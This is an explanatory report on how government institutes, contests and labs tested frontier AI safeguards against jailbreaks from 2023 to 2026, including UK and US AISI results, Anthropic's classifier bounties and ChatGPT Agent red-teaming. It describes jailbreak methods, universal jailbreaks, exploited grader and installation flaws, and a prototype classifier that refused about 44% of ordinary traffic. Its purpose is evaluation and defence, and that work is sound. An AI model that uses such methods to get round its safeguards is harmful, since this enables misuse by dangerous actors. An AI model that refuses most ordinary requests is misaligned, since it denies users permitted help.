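# Government and independent tests of frontier AI safeguards, 2023 to 2026

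## What outside testers measure and how

Companies that build the most capable AI models forbid some uses, such as getting help to make a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and they build defences to enforce the ban. Since 2023, government institutes, competition organisers, universities and non-profit groups have tried to break those defences, sometimes to help the company repair them and sometimes to inform the public. Their findings can look contradictory. Xander Davies, who works on a team that runs such tests for the UK government, pointed out in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that anyone following social media would think the models very easy to break, while anyone reading certain company papers might think the reverse. The findings differ partly because some models have much better defences than others, and partly because testers count different things under different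 conditions.

### Safeguards, jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

Safeguards are the measures a developer uses to stop misuse of a model. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Classifiers, which are separate models, screen user inputs and model outputs and block what they classify as harmful. Developers may also check users' identities, suspend or ban accounts and, in serious cases, report users to the police. They also patch safeguards by collecting successful attacks and retraining the model or the classifiers against them. A test may cover all of these measures or only some, so readers need to know which ones it covered to interpret its result.

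A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to give help its safeguards are meant to block. A single success may embarrass the company without being much use to anybody dangerous. Someone trying to produce a pathogen has a long project ahead, in which each failed step raises new questions, so they need a method that keeps working. A universal jailbreak is a reusable method that works across a wide range of prohibited requests on a given model.

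Testers define a "universal" jailbreak differently. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a procedure that a machine could run, or a person could apply without thought, to turn any question into an input that gets the answer an unrestricted model would give. The UK institute uses a similar standard, requiring policy-violating information about as accurate as a similarly capable model without safeguards would supply. FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, requires a success rate above 75% in at least one domain of misuse. One tester can therefore call an attack universal when another would not.

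The emphasis on universal jailbreaks rests on the assumption that causing harm takes a long time and many questions. Clymer and colleagues concede that their argument is hard to make for threats that require only a handful of requests.

### Who tests, and on whose terms

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is a publicly funded government organisation. It began evaluating models in November 2023 and had studied more than 30 by the time it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It needs developers' consent to test their models, and it describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "voluntary collaborations". The report charts safeguard results without naming the models, and the institute keeps the details of its high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse.

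Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, and by the autumn of 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Its independence is in doubt. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), an Associated Press story from November 2026, its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a version of the same story, adds that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August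 2026 without releasing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders cannot check the American tests against it.

Competition organisers recruit testers from the public. Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran a challenge with UK AISI in which people attacked models in many situations. The sponsors who fund the prizes may be government bodies or developers whose own models are targets. A contest attracts far more people than an institute could hire, but the organisers choose the targets and the scoring, and participants focus on what wins prizes.

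Academic and non-profit groups get most of their money from grants and university budgets, and many of them use only the access that any customer can buy. These groups don't need permission to run their tests, but they know little about the systems they are attacking. FAR.AI publishes a ranking that names the developers and privately sends the unredacted transcripts to the companies concerned.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers typically grant deeper access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that a developer can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. They want auditors to disclose their financial ties, and they want new ways of paying for audits that make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. Many of these writers work for organisations that carry out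 or promote such assessments, so they have some stake in these changes. The developer's influence over publication matters to anyone reading test results, because outsiders cannot tell how many tests went unpublished.

### Four measures of effort

Expert time is the number of hours a skilled red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to test it) needs to find or build a working universal jailbreak. UK AISI uses this measure, and in December 2025 it reported a forty-fold difference between two models. Davies calls time to attack a "pretty rough metric", and the result does depend on who the tester is and what they already know. An expert who remembers a public attack that still works will finish in minutes. The figure also covers only experts, and UK AISI expects that a novice would take far longer to develop a comparable attack.

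Attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) criticizes a published comparison in which one jailbreak method scored 89% and another 31% on the same model. The first method drew 392 responses to each request and kept the best, while the second drew only one. If a single try succeeds with probability *p*, then at least one of *K* independent tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A method that succeeds on 1% of single tries would therefore score 98% if given 392 independent tries per request.

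They also checked how much of a jailbreak's reported success could come from repetition alone. They sent Llama 2 7B Chat, an older Meta model, harmful requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each, with the randomness of the model's output turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. In an earlier study by other researchers, the best of 17 purpose-built methods reached 88% on the same model, but the two studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough.

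The judge is a problem of its own. Nobody reads thousands of responses by hand, so another model usually decides which ones count as successes, and it makes mistakes. The expected success rate is

measured rate = (true successes the judge catches) × *α* + (failures it wrongly flags) × (1 − *α*),

where *α* is the true rate and both terms in brackets are proportions. Chouldechova and colleagues give the case of two models with the same true rate of 50% and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. If it catches 90% of real successes on one model and wrongly flags 30% of failures, the measured rate is 60%. If on the other model the proportions are 76% and 16%, the measured rate is 46%. The second model appears safer, and the whole gap is the judge's error.

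The same researchers also found that a widely used set of 160 "harmful" prompts included a request for tips on using adult dating apps. A model that answers it breaks no sensible rule, but the answer is counted as a successful attack.

The number of attempts an attacker makes before one works is worth reporting separately because some safeguards monitor the user. Each blocked attempt can leave a record, and enough records lead to a ban. An automated method that needs thousands of attempts may therefore be useless against a developer who closes accounts quickly but work well against one who doesn't.

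Money spent per jailbreak found is the newest of the four measures. FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks, most of them adapted from public sources, combined them at random into 1,000 candidates, and calculated the average cost of finding a universal one. A dollar figure is easy to understand and does not depend on whether one expert had a good day, but it does depend on how the search is done. When experienced people chose the combinations, they found several times as many universal jailbreaks in the two weaker models, from half as many candidates.

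An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. For Model A, every forbidden request has a 2% chance of success on each try. Model B always answers the same fifth of forbidden requests, perhaps because the classifier does not cover their topic, and never answers the rest, however often the user asks. The costs and hours in the table are also invented, and assume that each automated candidate costs $3 to run.

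| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, one try per request | 2% | 20% |
| Success rate, best of 100 tries per request | 87% | 20% |
| Expert time to a universal jailbreak | 20 minutes | 9 hours |
| Cost per universal jailbreak, automated search | $150 | more than $1,000 |

Model A is much weaker against a patient attacker with a long list of questions, although a company selling it would quote the first row, which is accurate.

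### Blank results and unequal access

The entry "more than $1,000" means the search found nothing. Suppose the tester ran 1,000 independent candidates against Model B and all of them failed. If the true success rate were 0.3% per candidate, this would still happen about one time in twenty. The tester can therefore rule out, with roughly 95% confidence, any rate above 0.3%, so a success takes at least 333 candidates on average, or about $1,000. It could cost much more, or there might be nothing to find. Timm and colleagues report their own unsuccessful searches this way, as the least a systematic attacker would likely have to spend, with "potentially an unbounded amount more" on top.

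The bound also holds only for the kind of search that produced it. The FAR.AI study left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses as they go, and such an attack might succeed for less than the stated minimum. The same caution applies to hours. If a team gives up after thirty hours, then that team with those methods needed more than thirty, and a team with a better idea might need two. (A successful test has the opposite limit. It shows that nine hours were enough, and leaves open whether one would have been.)

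A time figure alone also doesn't show how much access the testers had. In a black-box test, they have only what an ordinary user sees. In a grey-box test, the developer adds information or permissions, such as a description of how the safeguards work, a signal showing which classifier blocked a request, or accounts exempt from bans. Suppose a black-box team and a grey-box team each report taking six hours to get past different safeguards. The grey-box team probably faced the stronger defence, because the black-box team had to spend some of its time working out what was stopping it. Nobody can say how much stronger, because there is no way to convert the extra access into hours. A table that lists the two figures side by side therefore invites a comparison they cannot support.

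Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so an attacker can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off any classifier. The developer cannot patch copies on other people's machines.

### UK AISI's stated method

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) set out how it thinks such tests should work in two documents, which are the stated basis for its later tests. *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) gives developers five steps. First, they should state what the safeguards have to achieve, against whom, and on what assumptions. Second, they list the safeguards, including those that control access and those that keep the rest effective over time. Third, they gather evidence, which can include red-teaming, automated attacks, and fixed sets of test questions, with outsiders either producing it or checking it. Fourth, they plan regular reassessment, because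 new jailbreaks will appear after release. Last, they decide whether all of this is enough, write down why, and preferably publish a version with the sensitive parts removed.

The principles do not specify how strong safeguards must be. In May 2025, UK AISI and collaborators at Redwood Research, MATS and MIT offered one answer in an example safety case (Clymer et al.). A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each claim, that a system is safe enough in a given setting. The example uses a hypothetical developer and hypothetical numbers.

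The red team gets a set of harmful requests that experts have chosen to represent a real route to harm. A grader scores each answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the model without safeguards). For each red-teamer, the developer plots requests fulfilled against hours spent evading safeguards. Account bans would keep interrupting the work, so the developer measures them separately. Red-teamers learn when they would have been banned, and the developer adds to their hours the time a second team needed to get past the identity checks.

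The curves then feed a model of risk. Let *Q* be the number of useful requests a would-be attacker gets through per day when nothing blocks them, and *E*(*r*) the total time it takes to evade safeguards for *r* requests. If *U*(*t*) is the chance of success after time *t* with an unprotected model, and *S*(*t*) the chance with a protected one, then

*S*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *U*(*r*/*Q*).

In this calculation, safeguards only delay the attacker. Making 30 requests at three a day takes ten days on an unprotected model. If evading the safeguards adds twenty days, the attacker reaches on day 30 the point they would otherwise have reached on day 10, and many attackers will have given up before then. The developer averages the success probability over how long attackers are willing to persist, multiplies by the expected number of attempts a year and the damage per success, and subtracts the risk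 that would exist with no AI model.

The equation also shows why universal jailbreaks get so much attention. Without one, *E*(*r*) climbs with every new request, but an attacker only has to find a universal jailbreak once, and *E*(*r*) then stays nearly flat until the developer patches the vulnerability or closes the account.

For the result to be a cautious estimate, the red team has to be better at evading safeguards than the attackers it stands in for. Clymer and colleagues therefore want contractors with a proven record of doing so, a bonus for success, and no shares in the company. The team may tackle requests in any order, buy jailbreaks on the black market, and know at least as much about the safeguards as the attacker would. However, they assume the attacker is a novice with under $30,000 to spend, so the estimate does not apply to a well-funded group.

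The argument also depends on the developer continuing to test after release and acting within a month of seeing the risk approach its limit. A month is quick enough in the simulation, where a universal jailbreak appears without warning and the risk takes three months to cross the threshold, but it would be too slow for a threat that needs only days. The paper describes the calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and much of the evidence in the argument is listed as "expert assessment". These weaknesses seem acceptable in exchange for making the assumptions visible, but they leave the final risk figure much less certain than the hour counts used to calculate it.

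For each model it charts, UK AISI's trends report gives the time taken to find one strong universal jailbreak, but not the curve or the risk estimate that the full method would produce. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. It recommends, among other things, that developers publish how often their safeguards block harmless requests. The four measures of effort don't capture this, so a model that refused every question would score best on all of them.

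## The first government tests, 2023 to 2024

The British and American institutes both date from early November 2023, when the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety. Gina Raimondo, then US Secretary of Commerce, told the summit on 1 November that her department would set up an institute to evaluate frontier models. She also promised a formal partnership with the British institute, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. The British institute opened the next day. It grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team that had spent four months recruiting evaluators, and its job was to test new models before and after release, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. By February 2024 it had about two dozen researchers (UK AISI, *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, 2024).

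On 1 April 2024, Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, the UK technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two institutes. According to the UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a shared approach to evaluating models, run at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model, and explore exchanging staff. They would share information as far as national laws and contracts allowed.

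### The public test at DEF CON

In August 2023, three months before the institutes existed, members of the public attacked leading models in a contest at DEF CON, a large hacker convention. AI Village, SeedAI and Humane Intelligence ran the contest with White House backing. In a White House account, *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, Mislove (2023) called it the first public assessment of its kind. Eight developers supplied models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each participant had 50 minutes with a randomly chosen model, according to TechRepublic's *DEF CON Generative AI Hacking Challenge Explored Cutting Edge of Security Vulnerabilities*.

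The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, report 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations. Participants submitted 6,384 of these conversations as successes, and the judges accepted 2,702, or 42% of submissions (the slides give 45.39%, which doesn't match their totals). The 42% rate overstates how often attacks succeeded, because people submitted a conversation only when they thought they had succeeded. Accepted submissions made up about 15% of all conversations.

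Most of the 21 challenges had little to do with misuse. Judges accepted 76% of the submissions that showed a model making arithmetic errors, but only 20% of those meant to show it excusing human rights abuses, according to ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses*. One well-known trick for overriding a model's instructions failed in all 580 tries. More than half of the submissions succeeded when the task was to extract a hidden credit card number or gain administrator rights on a fictitious company's network.

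The event could not show which vendor's safeguards were better. The conversations that Storchan, Kumar and colleagues analysed did not name the vendors. In a passage reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), they explain that some vendors had supplied research models with little safety training, while others had supplied a model with additional safety layers. Participants did not have to find a method that worked on more than one task, so the contest provides no evidence about universal jailbreaks. Later competitions kept the open entry and the prizes.

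### UK AISI's update of May 2024

In April 2024 UK AISI ran a baseline exercise on five publicly available large language models from major laboratories. It published the results in May in *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI*, its first technical post, which identified the models only as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. The tests covered chemistry and biology, cyber attacks, the ability to act as an agent (using software tools to carry out a task in many steps), and safeguards.

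The capability results matter for judging the safeguards, because a jailbreak can expose only the abilities a model already has. Several of the models answered more than 600 expert-written chemistry and biology questions about as well as people with doctorates. They were much weaker at carrying out tasks. They solved hacking puzzles written for high-school students but struggled with those for university students, and none of the models UK AISI tested on long software tasks completed one.

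UK AISI published safeguard results for four of the five models. It gave no reason for leaving out Yellow, though it had concentrated some of its tests on the most capable models. The harmful requests came from HarmBench, a public collection of requests that models ought to refuse, and from a private set that UK AISI wrote. The private requests were for harmful information that an innocent user would hardly ever need, in areas of particular concern.

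Testers put the questions to each model in two ways, first directly and then using an attack developed in-house for that model. The attacks were basic, could run automatically, and were black-box, meaning they used only the standard queries that any customer can send. UK AISI developed each attack on a small set of questions and then measured it on a separate set. Without the separate set, a high score could have meant only that the attack worked on the questions used to develop it.

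A grader model, supplemented by human experts, judged whether each answer complied with the request. UK AISI reported results for a single attempt and for the most compliant of five attempts. Compliance alone would have been a poor measure of harm, because some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, and a model might comply but write nonsense. UK AISI therefore also asked the models harmless questions on similar subjects, with and without the attack, and compared how many answers were correct.

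Without an attack, most models rarely complied with harmful questions, but Green complied with up to 28% of the private ones. With the attack, every model complied with almost every harmful question in both sets at least once in five attempts. Correctness on the harmless questions did not fall substantially. UK AISI concluded that all the models it tested "remain highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks", and that some would provide harmful outputs even when nobody tried to get round their safeguards.

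Repetition inflates the five-attempt figure, because a model that resisted more than half of the individual attempts could still have complied at least once with almost every question. This matters for ranking the models but hardly at all for judging the danger, since an attacker can send the same question five times in a few seconds. The test of correctness was also indirect. It showed that the attack left the models' knowledge of nearby subjects intact, and UK AISI said only that the models "may" supply correct as well as compliant answers.

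Each of these attacks came close to what is now called a universal jailbreak, because a single procedure worked on nearly all of the held-out questions. UK AISI did not publish how long its staff took to develop the attacks, and it did not examine account bans or monitoring. It listed as future work how plausible it was that users would find a given attack and what the other layers of safeguards would do. Each developer received the detailed findings for its own model. The public could not tell which model was Green, so people could not avoid it or ask its developer for an explanation.

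### The joint test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Testing a model before its release is harder to arrange than testing one already on sale, because the developer has to grant access. By June 2024, UK AISI had tested the first version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and shared the results with the American institute. Anthropic reported this in its documentation for the model, which is quoted in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post's author suspected that the testers had received only very shallow access, reasoning that Anthropic would have advertised anything deeper. That is a guess, but nothing in the quoted passage contradicts it.

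US AISI and UK AISI jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024. They had a "limited period of access" and did not publish its length. Anthropic saw their initial findings before the release. The institutes published their findings on 19 November, four weeks after the release, in a technical report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) and a shorter summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*.

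The test covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and safeguards. The institutes ran separate tests in each area, and UK AISI withheld its biology findings. The two teams collaborated mainly by comparing methods and interpretations, which was useful for the safeguards because both teams had tried one attack in common.

UK AISI tested the upgraded model mostly with an attack it had developed against the previous version, based on a publicly known strategy. It also used two other public attacks with little or no change. It took harmful requests from HarmBench and from a private set on criminal activity that it had prepared in consultation with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. Another model judged whether each answer complied. The table gives the share of requests that each version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with.

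| Attack, as UK AISI labelled it | Requests | Tries per request | June 2024 version | October 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known Attack #1 | HarmBench | 1 | 98.7% | 77.8% |
| Known Attack #1 | Criminal activity | 1 | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| Known Attack #2 | HarmBench | 1 | 25.0% | 35.7% |
| Known Attack #2 | HarmBench | 5 | 35.7% | 60.7% |
| Known Attack #3 | A different set | 20 | 53% | 19% |

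UK AISI warned against reading the first two rows as progress by Anthropic. An attack tends to do disproportionately well on the model it was developed against, so the fall from 98.7% to 77.8% may only show that the attack suited the new version less well. The second attack worked better on the new version than on the old. The third worked much worse on the new version, and the answers it did get were shorter and less helpful, although UK AISI described that result as exploratory. I would not draw a trend from three attacks with mixed results.

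Five tries raised the first attack's success rate on the new version to 97.8% for HarmBench and 85.3% for criminal activity. If every criminal-activity request had the same 71.8% chance of success on each try, five tries would have succeeded on 99.8% of them. The attack instead failed all five times on about one request in seven, so the refusals were concentrated on particular requests. UK AISI thought the attack might suit technical questions better than the other kinds of task in the criminal set.

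The judge's mistakes could not have changed the results much. UK AISI staff read at least 80 of the answers that the judge had marked as compliant for each combination of model, questions and attack, or all of them where there were fewer. They agreed with the judge more than 95% of the time, except for Known Attack #1 on the new version, where they agreed more than 90% of the time. If one in ten of the verdicts on that attack was wrong, the true compliance rate on HarmBench would be about 70%. The attack also did not noticeably reduce the model's abilities. On a set of difficult but harmless science questions, the new version scored 60.6% without it and 60.1% with it.

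UK AISI also tested the model as an agent, on tasks such as fraud and cybercrime that required it to use several software tools. The tools were imitations, which made the tasks easier than real ones. Without an attack, the agent complied with 12.9% of the tasks, and a simple reusable attack raised this to 84.4%. Its score for how well it carried out the tasks, which was measured separately, rose from 5.8% to 70.6%.

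US AISI ran its own tests on three categories of HarmBench requests: cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons and drugs, and other illegal activities. It used four attacks from the public internet, its own red-teaming and UK AISI, with little or no modification. A grader model, calibrated against 50 hand-marked answers, scored each answer from 1 (no help) to 5 (exceptionally helpful). Without an attack, 98% of the answers scored 1. Under each attack, at least half scored 4 or 5, and at least 14% scored 5.

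One of the four attacks was UK AISI's Known Attack #1 under another name. UK AISI found that 77.8% of single answers complied, and US AISI found that at least half were detailed and accurate by its grader's standard. The two figures are consistent because some answers comply without being very useful.

Both institutes found that the safeguards could be bypassed. US AISI found that variants of public jailbreaks led the model to comply with most harmful requests in every category it tested. UK AISI judged that the safeguards "would not reliably prevent determined actors from extracting responses to malicious queries". In the shorter summary, it wrote that the version of the safeguards it had tested "can be routinely circumvented". Both institutes added that this was consistent with earlier research on models from companies other than Anthropic.

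The institutes also noted that they had tested only the safeguards built into the model, and that a developer has other ways to prevent misuse. They expected that real users, given more time, would find techniques that bypassed the safeguards more thoroughly. US AISI wanted future tests to account for "the time and information needed to construct a jailbreak", because this would help show which actors could do it. The report does not include these times. Neither team had tuned its attacks to the new model, so the compliance rates are best read as a minimum for what a patient attacker could have achieved in October 2024.

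### The joint test of o1

OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, and US AISI and UK AISI published their evaluation on 18 December. The model was of a new type that reasons at length before it answers. Their technical report (2024) covers three domains: cyber attacks, biology, and software and AI development. The institutes did not test o1's safeguards, and their summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives no reason.

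The model version and access that OpenAI provided may partly explain this. The version tested lacked the full set of mitigations planned for the public release, so a jailbreak that worked on it might have failed on the product, and its refusals would also have been a poor guide to the product's behavior. It also had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so the testers had to adapt their software. They again had access for a limited, unstated period. UK AISI wrote that, because of time constraints and other limitations, it could not say how capable o1 could be at cyber tasks with more effort.

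In the capability tests, o1 mostly performed about as well as the models the institutes compared it with, including the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It did better in cryptography, where it solved three public hacking challenges that none of the others had solved. It completed 45% of the 40 challenges in that test when given ten attempts at each, compared with 35% for the next best model.

The o1 evaluation contains no finding on safeguards, good or bad. A reader could mistake this for a clean result because a very similar document published a month earlier had reported failures. Even where the institutes tested safeguards, they refused to vouch for the models. UK AISI wrote in *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* that its tests were not "government safety certificates".

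### Beliefs at the end of 2024

By the end of 2024, these tests had given good evidence that known methods could defeat the safeguards of leading models, and it was reasonable to conclude that they could do so within minutes. Two institutes using different graders had defeated the safeguards of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with mostly public attacks, and UK AISI had used simple attacks of its own to defeat those of four models it did not name.

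The estimate of minutes is an inference, because neither institute timed an attack in its published work that year. The ten-minute baseline that UK AISI reported in December 2025 is a later measurement. Minutes is surely right for someone who already had a working attack, since using it meant sending a few messages. The 2024 results don't show how long a skilled person would have needed to build one from scratch.

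The other, more hopeful belief was that greater capability might itself make models harder to break. OpenAI's *o1 system card* (2024) claimed that reasoning "can significantly improve the enforcement of our safety policies". This is plausible, because a model that thinks before answering may notice the real purpose of a disguised request. But OpenAI was describing its own product, and the institutes, which had access to a reasoning model that month, published nothing that could be used to check the claim.

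Little outside evidence was available at the time on whether greater capability made models' safeguards stronger or weaker, and it was mixed. The upgrade to Claude 3.5 Sonnet had made one old attack much less effective and another more effective. ITPro Today reported in its article on the DEF CON results that Anthropic researchers had found that models able to handle longer conversations were open to a new kind of jailbreak that exploited the length. Determining the overall effect of capability required comparing many models under the same attacks, which the public competitions of 2025 and 2026 came closer to doing.

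## Repeated testing with developers and of open-weight models in 2025

The government tests of 2024 had mostly measured refusal training, and public attacks got past it. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI added further defences, but only for a few subjects. Anthropic switched on a set of classifiers in May, when it released Claude Opus 4. OpenAI added similar defences in July for ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and run programs for the user. Both companies were mainly worried about weapons, above all biological ones. Anthropic said it had not designed its measures to deal with other kinds of misuse, to stop jailbreaks that are not universal, or to withhold single facts that anyone can look up.

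In 2024 the institutes tested a nearly finished model for a short period and then published a report. In 2025 they repeatedly attacked prototypes of the same safeguards while the developers' engineers fixed the flaws this exposed. This approach finds flaws faster, but its results are harder to interpret. A jailbreak that works one week may fail the next, and the number found depends partly on how many rounds the two sides had time for.

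### Anthropic's bug bounty

Anthropic calls its defences Constitutional Classifiers after the "constitution" it uses to train them, a list of plain-language rules about which content is allowed. For example, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) explains how the company turned these rules into classifiers. Anthropic had a model without safety training write requests and answers for every category of content, then translated and reworded them and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks. It trained two classifiers on the result. One screens what the user sends, and the other reads the model's answer as it appears and can cut it off partway.

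Anthropic tested a prototype through HackerOne, a company that runs programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, and about 183 were active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and ran into the classifiers at least three times. Over two months they looked for one method that would get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, protected by the classifiers, to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic described the system's design to them and offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the method got the model to answer.

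A grading model scored each answer against a list of expected details, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an unrestricted model's answer. None of the 113 reports met that standard on all ten questions, and nine met it on more than six. Sharma and colleagues also applied a stricter standard, which required as much detail as the unrestricted model gives. By that standard, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all of their reports.

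The number of hours behind this result is uncertain. Sharma and colleagues estimated it from usage logs, adjusted to match the hours participants reported, and they warn that participants may have overstated their time. Their central estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic's "over 3,000 hours" is based on the low end of that interval.

A bigger problem is that the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. No company could sell a product that refuses so often, so the bounty showed that classifiers can hold off a large group of motivated people when their designers accept almost any loss of usefulness. The payments also limit what can be learned from the stricter standard, because participants earned their money at half the detail and had no reason to push an attack further.

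Some of the partial successes were weaker than they looked, because participants often won points by exploiting the grader. They reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, or got very long answers that touched on many of the expected details. One report did seem to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic did not count it because it had benefited from an installation error that let up to 128 tokens (fragments of words) through after the classifier had flagged the answer. A real attacker could have used the same error, which is a good reason to test the whole product as well as the classifier.

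Sharma and colleagues also measured what each layer contributed by running a random sample of the participants' queries against several versions of the system. About 16% succeeded on a model with no safety training, 14% on one with refusal training, 2% once the input classifier was added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. The rate was low even without safety training because so many participants had watered down their questions. Refusal training reduced it only slightly, which fits what the institutes had found in 2024.

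To connect these results with real harm, the researchers imagined a project of many steps in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step, matching the best participant's rate. If the steps are independent, the chance of ten detailed answers in a row is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. They present this as an illustration, and the assumption of independence is weak because the questions varied in difficulty. The easiest of the ten was answered in more than 30 reports and the hardest in only four, so an attacker would get stuck at particular steps and could look for those answers elsewhere.

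### The public demonstration

Anthropic then built a version that needed less computing power. In automated tests with 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4% against the model with the new classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computing use by 23.7%. Because the developers had generated the attacks themselves, the company invited the public to try to jailbreak a guarded model from 3 to 10 February 2025.

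The demonstration had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part in more than 300,000 exchanges, an estimated 3,700 hours of work. Nobody got the model to answer all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants did in the last two days, and Anthropic judged that one of them (a team of two) had a universal jailbreak. It called another method borderline because the participant had to give the model parts of the answer and rework the method for several questions. The company paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

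The 3,700 hours is the total time spent by all participants, including the 335 who never finished, and averages about eleven hours each. People sometimes misquote it as the time needed to break the system. Anthropic did not publish how long the winning team worked, so the demonstration provides no figure for how long an expert would need.

Some conditions favoured the attackers. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was good enough, whereas a real attacker might have to try the recipe to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged for the week and banned nobody. However, a week is short, and the company announced the prizes only on the third day. The testers came from outside, but Anthropic chose the questions, ran the grader and decided which of the four methods was universal. To its credit, it published the failure and paid the prizes. Depending on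 how strictly it read its own rules, it would have counted anywhere from no universal jailbreaks to two.

### Later versions of the classifiers

Anthropic kept running paid tests as it redesigned the system, and published the results in January 2026. The old design's output classifier read the answer without the question, so it could miss a harmful answer whose meaning depended on the question. Its replacement, which Anthropic calls an exchange classifier, reads both together. The table gives results from *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) for the old design, the exchange classifier, and a version that uses less computation, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A "high-risk vulnerability" is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unrestricted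 model would give.

| System | Queries by paid testers | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks by paid testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 at half detail, after 27 hours on average |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 at half detail, after 100 hours |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail |

The exchange classifier looks about twice as strong per query, but that estimate rests on only two vulnerabilities. If it were only as strong as the old design, testers sending 226,000 queries would still have found two or fewer about one time in five. The hundred-hour figure comes from a single jailbreak, and testers reported their own hours.

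The last column also uses two different standards. For the first two systems, Cunningham and colleagues counted universal jailbreaks that drew out half the detail of an unrestricted model's answers. For the two-stage version, they reported that no attack matched an unrestricted model's detail on every question. That is harder for an attacker to achieve, so the "none" is less impressive than it looks beside the 4 and the 1. The researchers also acknowledge in a footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

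The final production version adds a classifier that reads the model's internal activity and uses very little compute. It flagged 0.05% of ordinary traffic in a trial, and testers found no universal jailbreak that drew out fully detailed answers in more than 1,700 hours of paid work. This is a large improvement on the 2025 prototype, which blocked nearly half of its users' requests.

Attacks now also make the model's answers worse. The researchers tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions using two attacks that had got past the older classifiers. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% with one attack and to 32.3% with the other. In October 2024, the attack that UK AISI used on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had barely lowered the model's score on a similar test. However, the difference between the two attacks suggests that somebody will find a method that does less damage.

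### Seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI had no firm evidence that ChatGPT Agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but decided to treat it as if it could. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (17 July 2025) describes several layers of safeguards. The company trained the model to refuse help with weapons and to avoid detailed advice on research that could serve good or bad purposes. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, a second model decides which category the content belongs to and whether the user may see the answer. Staff and automated systems also look for accounts to ban.

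On a deliberately hard set of examples, the second model caught 84% of the harmful content, and about a third of what it flagged was acceptable. OpenAI chose to accept false alarms so that the model would miss less. The other layers were needed to stop the one harmful example in six that it missed, and outside testers attacked all the layers together.

| Testers | What they had | Result |
|---|---|---|
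| 16 specialists with doctorates relevant to biosafety | The product's web interface before release, with early safeguards | 179 submissions, 16 above OpenAI's risk threshold |
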